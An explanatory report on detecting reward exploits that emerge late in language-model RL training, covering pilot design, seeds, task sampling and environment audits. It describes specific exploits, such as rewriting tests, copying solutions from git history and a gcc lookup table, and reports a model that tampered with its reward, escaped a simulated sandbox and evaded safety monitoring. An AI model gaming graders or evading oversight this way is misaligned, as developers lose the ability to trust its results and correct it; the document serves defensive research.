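# Pilot runs, checkpoint audits and rollbacks for catching reward exploits that emerge late in training

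## Why some reward exploits appear late in training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), mostly for work that a machine can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model being trained is called the policy. Its behaviour is sampled, so the same task yields a different attempt each time, and each attempt is called a rollout. An environment consists of a task, the tools the policy may use, and the grader that scores the result. Some graders are programs that run tests, and others are language models that work from a list of criteria. The score is called the reward, and one round of sampling, scoring and adjusting is called a training step.

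The reward only approximates what the developer wants. For example, passing unit tests is a proxy for working code, and a policy can sometimes pass the tests with code that doesn't work (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). A reward exploit, or reward hack, is behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended task.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment small enough to show a reward exploit in full. The policy has to combine a handful of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It can write to two files, one with the problem and a blank for the answer, and the other with the test. It can earn full reward by finding the right expression, rewriting the test so that it always returns "True", or changing the target to a number it knows how to reach. Khalifa and colleagues could tell these apart only because they kept a held-out check,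 a stricter test of the task that never feeds into the reward.

Some exploits take over within a few dozen steps, while others don't appear for hundreds. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, against a language-model grader with a known weakness added for each run, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words. In six of eight settings, the policy came to exploit the weakness, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. A developer who tried any of these recipes (the starting model, the tasks and their order, and the training settings) for 60 steps would have seen nothing wrong.

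### How training amplifies a rare success

The delay comes from how the training method turns rewards into adjustments to the policy. Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each task, the policy produces a group of rollouts, and the grader scores them all. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more rollouts per task than older methods use, because the advantage depends entirely on how a rollout compares with the others in its group, not on its absolute score.

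If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. With a pass-or-fail grader, if each rollout passes with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains both passes and failures with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, which is close to G × p when passes are rare (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*). Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, showed that a pass then has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a failure has −√(p/(1 − p)). With one pass in a group of 16, those are about +3.9 for the pass and −0.26 for each failure. Mroueh also proved that if the starting model's pass rate is above zero, repeated rounds of training settle at a higher one, and the same math applies whether the passes are honest or come from an exploit.

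An exploit has to get through several stages before anyone notices it. First, the policy must sample it. If an exploit turns up once in 10,000 rollouts and each training step draws 256 rollouts (16 on each of 16 tasks), it will appear about once every 39 steps.

When the exploit does appear, training reinforces it only if it scores above its group's average. If the other fifteen rollouts fail, the exploit gets the full advantage of +3.9. If eight of them pass honestly, the exploit and each honest pass get 0.88. If all fifteen pass, it gets nothing. Each time the exploit is reinforced, it becomes more likely to appear in later groups, where it can be reinforced again. Its frequency therefore stays flat for a long time and then climbs steeply.

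Wang and colleagues found that the policy discovered a weakness sooner when the rewarded quirk was already more common in good answers than in poor ones, because ordinary training then reinforced both together. Self-praise, whose odds were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, took off last, at steps 460 and 478. Once a quirk took off, how quickly it became more common depended instead on how easily the policy could produce it.

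An exploit may appear late because it is rare, and the policy may generate thousands of rollouts before the grader first rewards it. It may also need a skill that the policy lacks at the start. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes coding agents that learned, in later stages of training, to fetch published solutions with various git commands after the developers had closed the obvious leaks. An exploit may also emerge when the policy stops gaining reward from honest solutions and can gain more by exploiting the grader. Khalifa and colleagues saw models turn to exploitation once their true reward had levelled off.

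Outside observers can't easily separate these causes. The Qwen Team attributes its late exploits to growing capability, but a policy late in training has also drawn many more samples, so rare exploits would produce a similar curve even without any growth in capability.

### The planted keyword

The cleanest measurement of rarity comes from *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (May 2026) by Prime Intellect, a company that hosts training runs for other developers. Its researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to write short pieces of prose, using 100 steps with a batch of 128 rollouts. Most of the experiments used a visible reward for following stated rules, such as exactly five sentences, no commas and all letters in lowercase. The researchers added a hidden reward for including one arbitrary word, often "silver", which no prompt mentioned. The total reward was a weighted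 sum of the two.

To test the effect of rarity, they dropped the rules, asked for a story about an ancient forest, and ran a separate experiment for each of six words. The last column below is the baseline frequency multiplied by the batch size.

| Hidden word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories contain it | Expected uses in a first batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
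| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.2 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.4 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.6 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 2 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 10 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 107 |

Above a frequency of about 1%, each doubling of the frequency saved three to five steps. This pattern fails below 1%, which Prime Intellect attributes to a search phase that takes up most of the time. That explanation fits the arithmetic, since below roughly 1% a batch contains, on average, less than one use of the word. However, the table has little data at low frequencies. Its three lowest frequencies are what one, two and three hits in 640 stories would give, and counts that small could easily have come out in a different order. Prime Intellect also gives only one figure per word, with no spread across seeds, the random starting conditions that make two runs of the same recipe differ.

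Task difficulty also mattered. With the rules restored and "silver" as the hidden word, the researchers varied only how many rules counted toward the visible score and how they combined those rules.

| How the visible reward worked | What the visible reward did | Steps until half the rollouts contain the word |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing: every rule must hold | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | at its maximum from the start | 47 |
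| Any one rule is enough | at its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The keyword spread fastest where the policy could gain no more reward from the task, because the task was either too hard or already solved. When rollouts earn nearly the same visible reward, the keyword bonus accounts for nearly all the difference in their total reward. Methods that divide by the spread of rewards in the group, such as GRPO, then turn even a small bonus into a full-sized training signal.

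Trying to block the word "silver" could backfire for the same reason. A rule against the letter "v" lowered the visible score the policy could reach and made the exploit stronger. Prompt wording also affected timing. With a line that forbade writing about metals, the exploit took off at step 41 instead of step 64.

In the runs where the keyword took off, its rate climbed from near zero to about half of all rollouts over roughly 20 steps. The variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of that takeoff. This peak is of limited use as a warning because the variance of any yes-or-no quantity is largest when yes and no are equally common, so by the time it peaks, half the rollouts already contain the exploit.

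Prime Intellect concluded that no exploit is rare enough to be safe and that rare exploits just take longer to emerge. The experiment supports this only for rates down to 0.16%. A hundred steps of 128 rollouts each produce 12,800 rollouts, so an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts would have had about a one in eight chance of appearing at all.

A harmless keyword also leaves out most of what makes real exploits difficult. Any model can write "silver" in any story without planning, but a coding exploit may take several correct moves in a row, and its form changes from one environment to the next. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit built in. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models on these problems and found that exploitation grew very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told the model to look for exploits. They suspect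 that these models do not transfer a tendency to exploit from one problem to another. Khalifa and colleagues put eight off-the-shelf models through reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat at the arithmetic game.

The scoring also differs. Prime Intellect rewarded the keyword on top of the task reward, so a policy that already did the task perfectly still gained by adding the word. In the arithmetic game, an exploit gets the same pass as an honest answer, so it gains nothing on a problem the policy always solves honestly. The finding that tasks too hard for the policy encourage exploits should therefore carry over to coding. The finding about tasks that are too easy probably does not, at least where the grader only passes or fails. Baseline frequency is also a weaker guide in coding. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found coding policies that started with a higher exploit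 rate yet took longer to reach the point where exploits dominate. A developer watching a real run also does not know which behavior to count, whereas Prime Intellect knew the keyword.

### When an exploit counts as having arrived

The exploit rate is the share of rollouts that contain a reward exploit, and the baseline exploit rate is that share before training. Onset is the first training step at which the exploit rate passes a stated threshold. Researchers choose very different thresholds. MacDiarmid and colleagues used 2% of episodes in a 2025 study of Anthropic's production environments, while Deng and colleagues used 50% of rollouts.

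How much the choice of threshold matters depends on the exploit. Wang and colleagues computed onset under twelve combinations of thresholds for the gap between the exploitable and clean rewards and for how common the quirk was among high-scoring answers. The choice moved onset by only 4 steps in one run, but by 142 in another, where the grader gave a bonus for a rigid three-part format. Even when the prompt asked for that format, the policy produced it in only 66% of attempts, compared with 95% or more for the other quirks. So almost any threshold gives a similar onset for an exploit the policy can already produce reliably, but for one it has to learn, "onset came at step 300" means little unless the threshold is also given.

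Developers who wait for a high exploit rate before acting can also miss earlier damage. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests. One exploit was to return an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with, and it already appears in a sample rollout from step 40. The paper defines onset as an exploit rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, which the model reached at about step 164. The pass rate on the complete tests had peaked at 49% some sixty steps earlier, near step 100, and was already falling. It ended at 12%.

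Anyone planning a long training run, the main run, therefore has four decisions to make. The first is how to design the pilot run, a cheaper run made beforehand. Its length, tasks and number of repeats determine whether a late exploit appears during it. The second is how to sample, because the number of rollouts per task and the breadth of the policy's exploration determine how likely a rare exploit is to appear at all. The third is how often to audit the checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training state saved during the main run, and what measures to use. A checkpoint audit is a planned search of a checkpoint for exploits. The fourth is when to roll back, which means discarding recent training and resuming from an earlier checkpoint. Rolling back requires a checkpoint from before the exploit spread, and in the keyword runs the exploit went from a rate near zero to half of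 all rollouts in only about twenty steps.

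## How long to run the pilot, how many times, and on what share of compute

The compute a pilot needs is roughly the number of runs, times the steps in each run, times the compute per step, which depends mostly on model size and the number of rollouts. Extra steps give a rare exploit more chances to appear and give the policy time to learn skills that an exploit may need. Extra seeds show how much of one run's outcome was luck. A larger model can carry out exploits that a smaller one can't, but it uses more compute. In the coding experiments of Deng and colleagues, a run took about 49 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) with a 4-billion-parameter model and about 13 with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so one large run used nearly as much compute as four small ones.

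### Why short pilots work for capability

Developers already use small runs to predict how well a long run will do at its task. The best evidence that this works comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained models on maths problems and, every 100 steps, measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the measurements:

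R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

Their largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because early training often departs from that shape. The fit put the ceiling at 0.645, and the run levelled off at about 0.65. The choice of curve mattered, because a power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a 45,000-hour run, and the later measurements again fell close to the curve. When they repeated one recipe three times, the fitted ceilings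 varied by at most 0.015 either way, so they treat 0.02 as the margin of error.

These forecasts used between a third and a half of the run they predicted. Khatri and colleagues first compared recipes much earlier, at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, or about 4% of their largest run. Pilots that short are less reliable even for predicting capability. Some recipes that led at small budgets ended up behind, and others broke down soon after a short pilot would have stopped. One recipe based on GRPO became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours because too many rollouts hit the length limit. The curve can't predict such failures because it describes only runs that stay stable.

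A curve can also fit the pilot well and still mispredict the rest of the run. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two kinds of curve, one that levels off and one that keeps rising, to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter model. Over those steps the two kinds were often nearly indistinguishable. When the researchers continued both runs to step 350, one run stayed closer to the rising curve and the other levelled off. The forecasts matched later results well on maths, which both runs had trained on, and less well on coding and planning.

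### Why a smooth reward curve can hide an exploit

Even a perfect forecast of the pass rate wouldn't reveal an exploit, because the measured pass rate is a sum:

measured pass rate = honest passes + passes earned by exploits

If honest passes fall from 60% of rollouts to 58% while exploits rise from zero to 5%, the measured pass rate climbs from 60% to 63%, and training appears to be going well. Testing on problems kept out of training doesn't help, because the same grader scores them, and an exploit that gets past the grader on training problems can do so on new ones too. To distinguish honest passes from exploits, a developer needs a held-out check, meaning one that isn't used to compute the training reward.

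A rare exploit also has too small an effect to see in the curve. If it occurs in 1% of rollouts, it adds at most 0.01 to the pass rate, which is half the 0.02 margin of error that Khatri and colleagues allow for their ceiling. It may then spread too fast for the measurements to catch. At the pace of Prime Intellect's keyword runs, the entire increase would happen between two measurements taken 100 steps apart.

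The pass rate is predictable partly because each measurement averages 16,000 attempts at problems that require many different skills. The onset of an exploit can depend on a few rollouts early in training, and averaging doesn't smooth out their effect.

### A pilot that found almost nothing

Short pilots still catch the exploits that a policy can reach quickly. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports several from early training and evaluation experiments. Models copied fixes from a project's Git history, and in one environment a model copied a finished implementation from a leftover build directory. The developers then removed the Git history that exposed fixes, the build files and the spare copies of the code, and protected the test files so that a policy could not change its score by editing them.

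EleutherAI had the opposite experience, even though it had planted the exploits itself. Each of its 26 exploit types had its own flawed grader, and the researchers measured exploitation as the gap between that grader's reward and the reward from a secure, held-out grader. They worked mainly with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, tried both single attempts and second attempts after feedback, and varied the mix of exploit types and the training settings.

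In EleutherAI's example run, the gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of that growth was spurious, because some flawed graders had too few tests and passed honest code that contained bugs. No run within the researchers' budget reached a high exploit rate without a prompt to look for exploits.

The environments were exploitable, but a developer who did not know about the 26 exploit types could easily have read this result as a sign that they were sound. In its next experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B (an open model from OpenAI) each found about 35% of them. When the prompt did not ask, GPT-OSS still exploited the grader in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. This experiment tested fine-tuning and not reinforcement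 learning, but it suggests that a pilot on GPT-OSS might have come out differently with the same problems and graders.

### What a clean pilot shows

Statisticians call data like EleutherAI's right-censored because observation stopped before the event happened. Medical trials have the same problem with patients who are still alive when the trial closes. If a 200-step pilot ends with the exploit rate below the chosen threshold, the correct entry in the planner's records is "later than step 200", because onset could come at step 201, at step 20,000 or never.

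If a 200-step run never reaches an exploit rate of 50%, recording 200 as its onset makes later calculations misleading. Deng and colleagues use this convention when they score forecasts. The median onset stays accurate as long as more than half of the runs reach the threshold. If fewer do, the median is the length of the runs. For one recipe with a lower learning rate, they used five real runs to predict the median of five others and got an error of exactly zero, probably because most runs in both groups never reached the threshold, so both medians equalled the last step.

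Several clean runs provide more evidence than one, but less than a planner might hope. If a share q of all possible runs of a recipe would reach onset by the pilot's last step, the chance that n independent runs all stay clean is (1 − q)^n. The table gives the largest q for which that chance is at least 5%.

| Clean runs | Share of runs that could still reach onset by the same step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
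| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |

One clean run therefore rules out almost nothing about how other seeds would behave, even over the same number of steps. Running more seeds provides no data on the steps after the pilot ends, so any claim about those steps needs an assumption about how the risk changes as training continues.

### How much seeds differ

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) measured the variation between seeds on a benchmark built from LeetCode programming exercises. The policy reads in the prompt that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution, and a loophole lets it write its own version of that function. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps, with 16 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task, so each run produced 102,400 rollouts. They repeated each recipe with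 ten seeds, which changed the order of the training data. They counted a run as exploiting if exploits came to outnumber correct answers, or if correct answers fell below half of their starting rate.

Without any monitor to discourage exploits, all ten runs on the hard problem set, where the model initially solved 20% of the problems, ended up exploiting. On an easier set, where it initially solved 49%, six of ten runs did, and exploitation began about 70 steps later on average. A developer who ran a single 400-step pilot on the easier set would have had a 40% chance of seeing a clean run, and could then have started a main run that was more likely than not to exploit. The chance that every pilot run was clean would have fallen to 16% with two seeds and about 6% with three. These figures are rough because the 60% exploit rate on the easier set comes from only ten runs, and the true rate could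 be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten.

When Wong and colleagues continued the easier runs to 800 steps, the exploit rate barely changed, so the clean runs were not just slower to find the exploit. The likely reason is that a run that gets good at honest solutions before it finds the exploit gains little by switching, so its risk falls as training continues.

Khatri and colleagues measured a very different kind of variation. The ceilings in their three runs of one recipe agreed to within 0.02, so one run is enough to estimate the ceiling. On the easier LeetCode set, the exploit took over with some seeds but not others. When it does take over, its timing is also uncertain. On the same benchmark, Deng and colleagues found that using five full runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five others gave an average error of 23.5%.

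The LeetCode results also show that EleutherAI's clean pilot is weak evidence about other environments. Both groups trained Qwen 3 models on coding problems. Wong and colleagues used a smaller model, but it learned to exploit in every run on the hard set. One possible reason is that all the LeetCode problems share one loophole, so each reinforced exploit makes the policy more likely to try the same trick on the next problem. EleutherAI had only about 29 problems for each exploit type. If the policy doesn't carry a trick from one type to another, as EleutherAI suspects, training has far fewer chances to reinforce each trick.

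### How small the pilot model can be

Using a smaller model takes the least compute of any way to get more runs, and in some environments the model's size makes little difference to the result. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that, without any measures to prevent exploits, Qwen3-4B ended with a hack rate of 79.0% and Qwen3-8B ended with 75.2% in the same environment. A pilot at half the size would have given nearly the same final hack rate.

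A pilot on a small model works only if the model is capable of the exploit. EleutherAI dropped Qwen 3 4B from its fine-tuning study because it failed to find many of the exploit types. The model also wrote faulty code when it tried to solve problems honestly, which inflated its apparent success at exploiting graders with too few tests. A pilot on a model like this would miss the harder exploits and produce false alarms for the easy ones.

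If the planner has to save money on the pilot, it is safer to shrink the model than to switch to a different family. Khalifa and colleagues gave three models the same training on their arithmetic game and then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. One of them, Qwen3-8B, had an exploit rate of 3% on HumanEval before reinforcement learning and 17% afterwards. The researchers conclude that larger models and those specialised in coding are more vulnerable, but all three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about size. It does show that models of similar size can differ a great deal, as does the gap between Qwen and GPT-OSS. The pilot model should therefore come from the same family as the main model and have had the same earlier training.

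### What share of compute goes to pilots

None of the researchers named above says what share of training compute developers use for pilots, whether to test capability or to look for exploits. The closest figure comes from Khatri and colleagues, whose study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, at least four times as much as its largest run. But that was a research project comparing many recipes to improve the pass rate. A developer who has already settled on a recipe would have no reason to use compute in that proportion.

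A planner can't take the pilot's share of compute from their forecasts either. The main forecast used the first half of the run itself, 50,000 GPU-hours, so it needed almost no extra compute. A pilot for finding exploits is usually a separate run, which the developer discards after learning from it. A planner therefore has to work out the pilot's compute from the number of steps and seeds it needs, then judge whether the main run justifies using that much.

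### One long run or several shorter ones

Suppose the budget covers 800 steps, which could be one run of 800 or two runs of 400. If an exploit has the same small chance h of taking hold at every step, the chance that it never does is (1 − h)^800 either way. But an exploit needs time to spread before anyone can see it, so one that takes hold near the end of a run goes unnoticed. The single run is slightly better because it has only one ending where this can happen.

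The choice between one long pilot and several short ones is clearer when the risk changes during training. On the easier LeetCode set, the risk fell. About 60% of runs had exploited the reward by step 400, and hardly any more had by step 800, so one 800-step run would have caught the exploit about 60% of the time and two 400-step runs about 84%. In other cases the risk rises. The self-praise exploit that Wang and colleagues studied increased sharply only after step 450, so ten 400-step pilots could all have missed it.

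The risk is most likely to rise while the policy is still improving, up to the point where its honest gains run out, which is when Khalifa and colleagues saw exploitation begin. This suggests a rule for dividing the budget:

1. Run one seed until the pass rate on the held-out check stops rising.
2. Continue long enough for an exploit to spread. That took about 20 steps in the keyword runs and over 120 in the coding run of Beigi and colleagues.
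3. If the run is still clean, spend the rest of the budget on new seeds of the same length, not on more steps.

The number of extra seeds depends on how rare an exploit the planner wants to catch. Three runs in total have a 94% chance of catching an exploit that takes over in 60% of runs. If the exploit takes over in only a quarter of runs, the planner needs eight runs in total for a 90% chance of catching it.

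If the budget runs out before the held-out pass rate levels off, one long run is better than several short ones, which would all stop before the riskiest stretch of training. In some main runs the pass rate never levels off, because the developer keeps adding harder tasks. No pilot within the budget can reach the later stages of such a run, so the developer has to look for late exploits in the main run's checkpoints.

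## Choosing the tasks for the pilot

The pilot's steps and seeds determine how many rollouts it can draw. The planner still has to choose which tasks to use them on, and each added task leaves fewer attempts for the others.

One environment often covers a family of tasks that share tools and a grader. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments containing about 2.2 million tasks. Suppose a planner pilots a similar mix with 102,400 rollouts, as many as Wong and colleagues drew in one LeetCode run, and one environment has an exploit that turns up once in 1,000 of its rollouts. The table shows what happens if the planner picks environments at random and divides the rollouts equally among them.

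| Environments in the pilot | Chance that the flawed one is included | Rollouts per environment | Average appearances of the exploit, if included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | 100% | 697 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 20% | 3,413 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 5% | 14,629 | 14.6 |

Averaged over many pilots, the exploit appears 0.7 times per pilot in all three designs, because the smaller pilots usually leave out the flawed environment but run it more often when they include it. In a pilot with all 147 environments, the policy would probably produce the exploit once or not at all, and nobody watching the exploit rate would notice. In a pilot with seven environments that include the flawed one, the policy would produce it about 15 times even if training didn't make it more common, so training would have a good chance to amplify it before the pilot ends.

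Using fewer environments makes no difference for an exploit that works in all of them, since the policy can practise it anywhere. Keeping all the environments but cutting the number of tasks in each doesn't help much either. The policy gets more attempts at exploits that work on a single task, but if the weakness is in a grader shared by an environment's tasks, that environment still gets the same 697 rollouts.

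The claim that training on a small subset makes exploits appear earlier is an inference from how training works. Experiments with small task sets have mostly measured ordinary learning, and they suggest that a policy can tolerate heavy repetition. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that, on maths, repeated training on a small dataset was nearly as effective as training on a larger one. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) used a single problem, with 1,024 rollouts per step. Accuracy on that problem levelled off before step 100, while accuracy on test problems kept rising. The policy overfitted the problem only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million rollouts.

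A bigger danger is that the policy masters the pilot's few tasks too soon. With a pass-or-fail grader, exploits then can't raise its reward, so the pilot stops producing new exploits and appears free of them. The planner can watch for this by tracking the share of groups in which every rollout gets the same reward, and add new tasks from the same environments when that share gets high.

A narrow pilot also gives little information about other kinds of task. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), two models trained on one or two puzzles got better at puzzles of the same type but not at other types. If exploits transfer as poorly, finding none in a pilot on spreadsheet tasks is no evidence that coding tasks are free of them.

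### What a random subset leaves out

A pilot run on a random 5% of the environments has a 95% chance of leaving out any particular one, so it will usually miss a flaw that exists in only one environment, however long it runs. If 100 environments share the flaw, the chance of leaving out all of them is about 0.6% (0.95^100).

Some real flaws affect far more environments than others. Zarov and colleagues audited rollouts every one to three days during their run and counted how many environments needed a fix for each kind of flaw. The last two columns below give the chance that a random sample of 7 or 30 of the 147 environments includes at least one that needed the fix.

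| Flaw | Environments | Chance with 7 | Chance with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy can see the reference answer or hidden test names | 60 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| A constant answer, such as "always fail", earns much of the score | 16 | 56% | 98% |
| A program meant to be written from scratch can call an existing one | 15 | 54% | 97% |
| A table of stored outputs passes the tests | 2 | 9% | 37% |

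Even when the pilot includes a flawed environment, the policy has to find the flaw. One of the two lookup-table exploits, in a task to write a C compiler, took considerable skill. The sandbox contained both the test programs and gcc, an existing compiler. To catch memorised answers, the grader also ran each submission on altered copies of the test programs, but the alterations only renamed identifiers and changed the spacing. One agent ran gcc on the test programs and stored each output under a fingerprint that ignored names and spacing. Its table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. A short pilot with a weaker model could include this environment without the exploit ever appearing.

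### Random, stratified, hard or suspected

Results from a random sample of environments generalise to the whole mix. If 30 of the 147 environments, picked at random, show no exploit, the planner can be 95% confident that no more than 12 of the rest have one. This limit covers only exploits that the pilot's policy would find with the same number of rollouts per environment. It also doesn't predict when exploits will start in the main run. They will usually start later there because each environment gets a smaller share of the rollouts, and task order also affects onset.

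The planner should draw environments first and then tasks within them, as Zarov and colleagues did in their main run. In their mix, 22 science and education environments hold 85% of the tasks. A random draw of 1,000 tasks would contain about 850 from those environments, about 42 from the 48 software environments and probably none from the four industrial ones.

A stratified draw takes some environments from each type, so it can't miss a type by chance. This matters because some sources of tasks are much easier to exploit than others. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to look for exploits in 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. The models found exploits in 22% of tasks overall, but in 53% of those from one benchmark, Terminal Bench 2.0. That benchmark supplied only 89 of the tasks, so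 a random sample of 40 would contain about two of them.

A stratified pilot estimates a separate rate for each type of environment, though the margins of error are wide when the sample has few environments of a type. To estimate the rate for the whole mix, the planner multiplies each type's rate by its share of the mix and adds up the results. If the sample has no environments of some type, the pilot can't estimate that type's rate or include it in the overall estimate. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested the first 49 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They came from only 2 of its 12 code repositories, so the exploitable share Rajan found can't be used as an estimate for the other ten. For a later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, Rajan drew 100 of 642 tasks, stratified by repository, and found 23 exploitable. This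 sample is a much better basis for estimating the exploitable share of the whole benchmark.

Weighting the pilot towards hard tasks should bring out more exploits, since the model will pass those tasks honestly less often. Most tests of finished models support this. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) ran five models on three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, and for most models and games the exploit rate rose with each level. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) made the honest solution harder and left the available exploits unchanged. The exploit rate rose or stayed level in all 13 models, although some increases were tiny, such as from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

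Khalifa and colleagues found the opposite. After reinforcement learning, their three models had exploit rates of 10% to 14% on LeetCode problems, lower than on the easier HumanEval set. They suggest that harder problems also make cheating harder to carry out. These results are compatible if the exploit rate depends on how hard the exploit is compared with the honest solution. The planner should therefore look for tasks that the policy rarely solves but whose graders are no harder to fool than those of other tasks.

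A pilot that skips the easy tasks measures the exploit rate only on hard ones, so it will probably overstate the rate across the mix at the start of the main run. The estimate may be closer later in the run, if easy tasks are sampled less often by then. Zarov and colleagues, for example, sampled each environment less often once the policy stopped improving on it, so the environments it had mastered made up a shrinking share of training.

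The planner can also weight the pilot towards environments that a reviewer has flagged or that policies exploited in earlier runs. This is the quickest way to see what an exploit looks like once training has amplified it. The results apply only to the environments tested, because the planner chose them as likely to fail.

These environments are also a good test of the developer's measurements. If the monitors miss exploits that the planner knows exist, a clean result in another environment is only weak evidence that it has no exploits.

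A few rollouts written to fit the grader are a better reason to suspect a task than a large number of ordinary mistakes. In one environment that Deng and colleagues built, a solution could earn full reward by passing only the example tests printed in the prompt. Among the rollouts that did so without solving the problem, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common and programs with hard-coded example answers were much rarer, yet the hard-coded answers came to dominate training. Deng and colleagues also ranked tasks by how strongly a rewarded exploit on one raised the exploit rate on others. Sample rollouts from the top three tasks took shortcuts such as hard-coding, which were not simply the most frequent failures.

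Because exploits can spread between tasks in this way, suspected environments are best kept in a separate pilot. If the planner mixes them into a random or stratified pilot, the policy may learn exploits from them and try those exploits on other tasks, and the results would then no longer represent the normal task mix.

### Training only on flawed environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the extreme case of a run on suspected environments. Anthropic deliberately trained a large Opus-class Claude model on 80 real environments. Its monitoring had caught models exploiting some of them in at least one earlier training run, and its reviewers had found the others exploitable.

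The resulting model would take potentially harmful actions to score well. Anthropic tested it in scenarios where another language model simulated the result of every tool call, so nothing it did reached a real system. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked the simulated infrastructure of both the company and third parties. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

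This is strong evidence that exploits can change a model's behaviour well beyond the tasks where it learned them, but much weaker evidence about a normal training run, because Anthropic chose all 80 environments for their flaws. In a normal mix, most environments should reward honest work (Anthropic flagged over 10% of its own production mix that spring, and some of those environments were merely broken). Honest tasks might dilute the effect, and Anthropic found evidence that environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduce it substantially. But a long main run with a small share of flawed environments could accumulate as many exploited rollouts as a short run with only flawed environments. A planner therefore can't scale the result down in proportion to the share of flawed environments, or use it to predict when exploits would take over.

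The flaws in the 80 environments were also already known, whereas a normal run contains flaws that nobody has noticed, which may be harder to exploit or to recognise in a rollout.

### Reviewing every environment

A pilot long enough to amplify a rare exploit has to leave out most environments, so the planner needs a check that takes less compute for the rest. One way to check them without training is to submit an empty answer, a constant answer and one that always reports failure, and confirm that each scores about zero. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, the policy wrote an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly that score.

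Asking a language model to attack each task costs more, but still very little. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 propose patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the bug, then ran them to see whether they behaved differently from the correct fix. Generating the patches cost $1.43 for 50 tasks, or about three cents per task, not counting the computing time to run them. The results depend heavily on the attacking model. Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4% of the tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% on the same tasks over three runs. The policy in training may become stronger than the attacker, so it may find exploits in tasks where a weak attacker found none.

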